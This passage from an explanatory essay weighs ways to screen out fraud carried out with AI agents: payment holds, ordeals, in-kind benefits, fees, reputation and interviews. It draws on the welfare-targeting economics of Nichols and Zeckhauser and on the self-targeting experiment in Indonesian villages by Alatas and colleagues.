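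With 100,000 honest claims a year, this means about 1,000 audits of honest people. If each audit cost the insurer $100, the total would be $100,000. The claimants would also have to find their paperwork, and someone who had thrown away a receipt could look like a fraudster.

### Delayed and staged approval

A delay between approval and payment gives the insurer time to cancel payments. If it holds every payment for a week, notices the agents' exploit after 2.4 hours and repairs the loophole five days later, it can cancel all 5,100 payments, worth about $2 million. This assumes it can tell which approved claims used the loophole.

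Holding payments helps much less if the insurer discovers the exploit late. With quarterly audits, a one-week hold would stop only about 12,000 of the 50,000 wrongful payments, because the insurer would already have sent the rest. A hold works best with frequent random audits.

Honest claimants wait a week too, which could be serious for someone who needs the money for rent. The insurer could pay $100 immediately and the other $300 after the hold. It could also pay long-standing customers at once, though new ones would still have to wait. Delays do little good at gates where approval takes effect immediately and is hard to reverse, such as one that lets code into a program people are already using.

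### Do ordeals screen out the right people?

Economists have studied a similar problem in welfare programmes, where governments want poor people to apply and others to stay away. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) use "ordeal" to mean a burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit and that helps nobody directly. In their example, a benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units leaves the needier person with a gain of 89, while the other would lose 1 unit by applying.

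An ordeal screens out impostors only if it is worse for them than for the intended recipients, or if they value the benefit less. Neither is necessarily true of fraud. A fraudster may want $400 as much as an honest claimant, and an agent can fill in a long form for a few cents, while a person without an agent spends an evening on it. Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* calls waiting time the most common ordeal in health care, but an agent can wait in an online queue at almost no cost. Long forms and online queues may now deter honest people more than fraudsters.

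Nichols and Zeckhauser also suggest providing benefits in a form that impostors value less. In one example, a programme pays $5,000 in cash to people who report low incomes, but some of them are hiding another $9,000 of income. If the programme instead gives $3,000 in cash and $2,000 worth of basic housing, the poor lose nothing, because they would have spent $2,000 on such housing anyway. Impostors gain less from cheating because they prefer better housing.

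An insurer could apply this idea by repairing a broken washing machine instead of paying for it. If a fraudster values an unnecessary repair at $100 instead of $400, the average gain from a false claim falls from $200 to $50, and after costs the fraudster loses $50.50 per claim. An honest claimant may lose the choice of repairer but still gets a working machine.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested ordeals in 400 Indonesian villages, using a government programme that paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half of the villages, officials surveyed households they thought might qualify and automatically enrolled those that passed a test of about 30 questions, mostly about assets such as a motorcycle or the type of roof. In the other half, families had to spend about half a day travelling a few kilometres, queueing and taking the same test.

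Requiring an application directed the money to poorer people. Recipients in villages that required one consumed 21% less per person than recipients in villages with the automatic system, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive benefits. The automatic system had missed many of these households. But only about 60% of the very poorest households applied, so even a small ordeal left out many of the people the programme was for.

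When Alatas and colleagues moved the registration site farther away, fewer people applied, but the longer trip deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions, so it did not screen out the rich any better. They infer from their model that richer families stayed away mostly because they expected to fail the eligibility test.

The size of the benefit explains why a small burden was enough. Six years of payments come to about $780. A household with a 5% chance of passing could expect $39, which may not be worth half a day, while one with a 40% chance could expect $312. If richer households had known a loophole that let them pass 90% of the time, they could have expected $702, and the trip would hardly have deterred them. Friction of this kind therefore depends on a test that already works fairly well.

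### People whom AI helped to apply

Fees can also deter honest people who were able to apply because of AI tools. In the earlier example of appeals with a one-in-ten chance of success, an AI tool made filing worthwhile, with an average gain of €95. A €100 fee would make filing unprofitable on average again, deterring even people who would have won. Refunding the fee to winners would leave an average gain of only €5, because most appeals fail and those applicants would still pay the fee.

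Reputation can shut out the same people. An article published by O'Reilly argues that institutions overwhelmed by plausible AI-written work will probably rely more on names they know, so papers might get read only if they come from Harvard. This favours incumbents over someone who has just used AI to develop a good idea and has no record to show. The email proposals had a similar problem. CircleID describes a plan by Camp and Liu to set the difficulty of the puzzle by the sender's record, because more than 95% of computers that start sending email are sending spam. Honest newcomers would have had to solve puzzles as hard as those given to spammers.

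Rejecting everything that looks AI-written would affect these applicants most directly. Bugcrowd opposes doing so because detection produces too many false positives and because some of the best security research now uses AI. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of 10,000 human-written applications, 200 applicants would have to prove they wrote their own or lose their chance. Correct flags can also hurt honest applicants who used AI only for translation. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that James Wilsdon and his colleagues expect agents to push application numbers higher but caution against clamping down on applicants' use of AI.

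UKRI plans to verify some applicants for higher-risk awards in person, for example by interview. An interviewer can ask how the experiment would work and what the applicant would do if it failed. Applicants who used AI to write the proposal can still answer well if they understand the project. But interviews take much more staff time than reading proposals, and an insurer could hardly afford one for every $400 claim.
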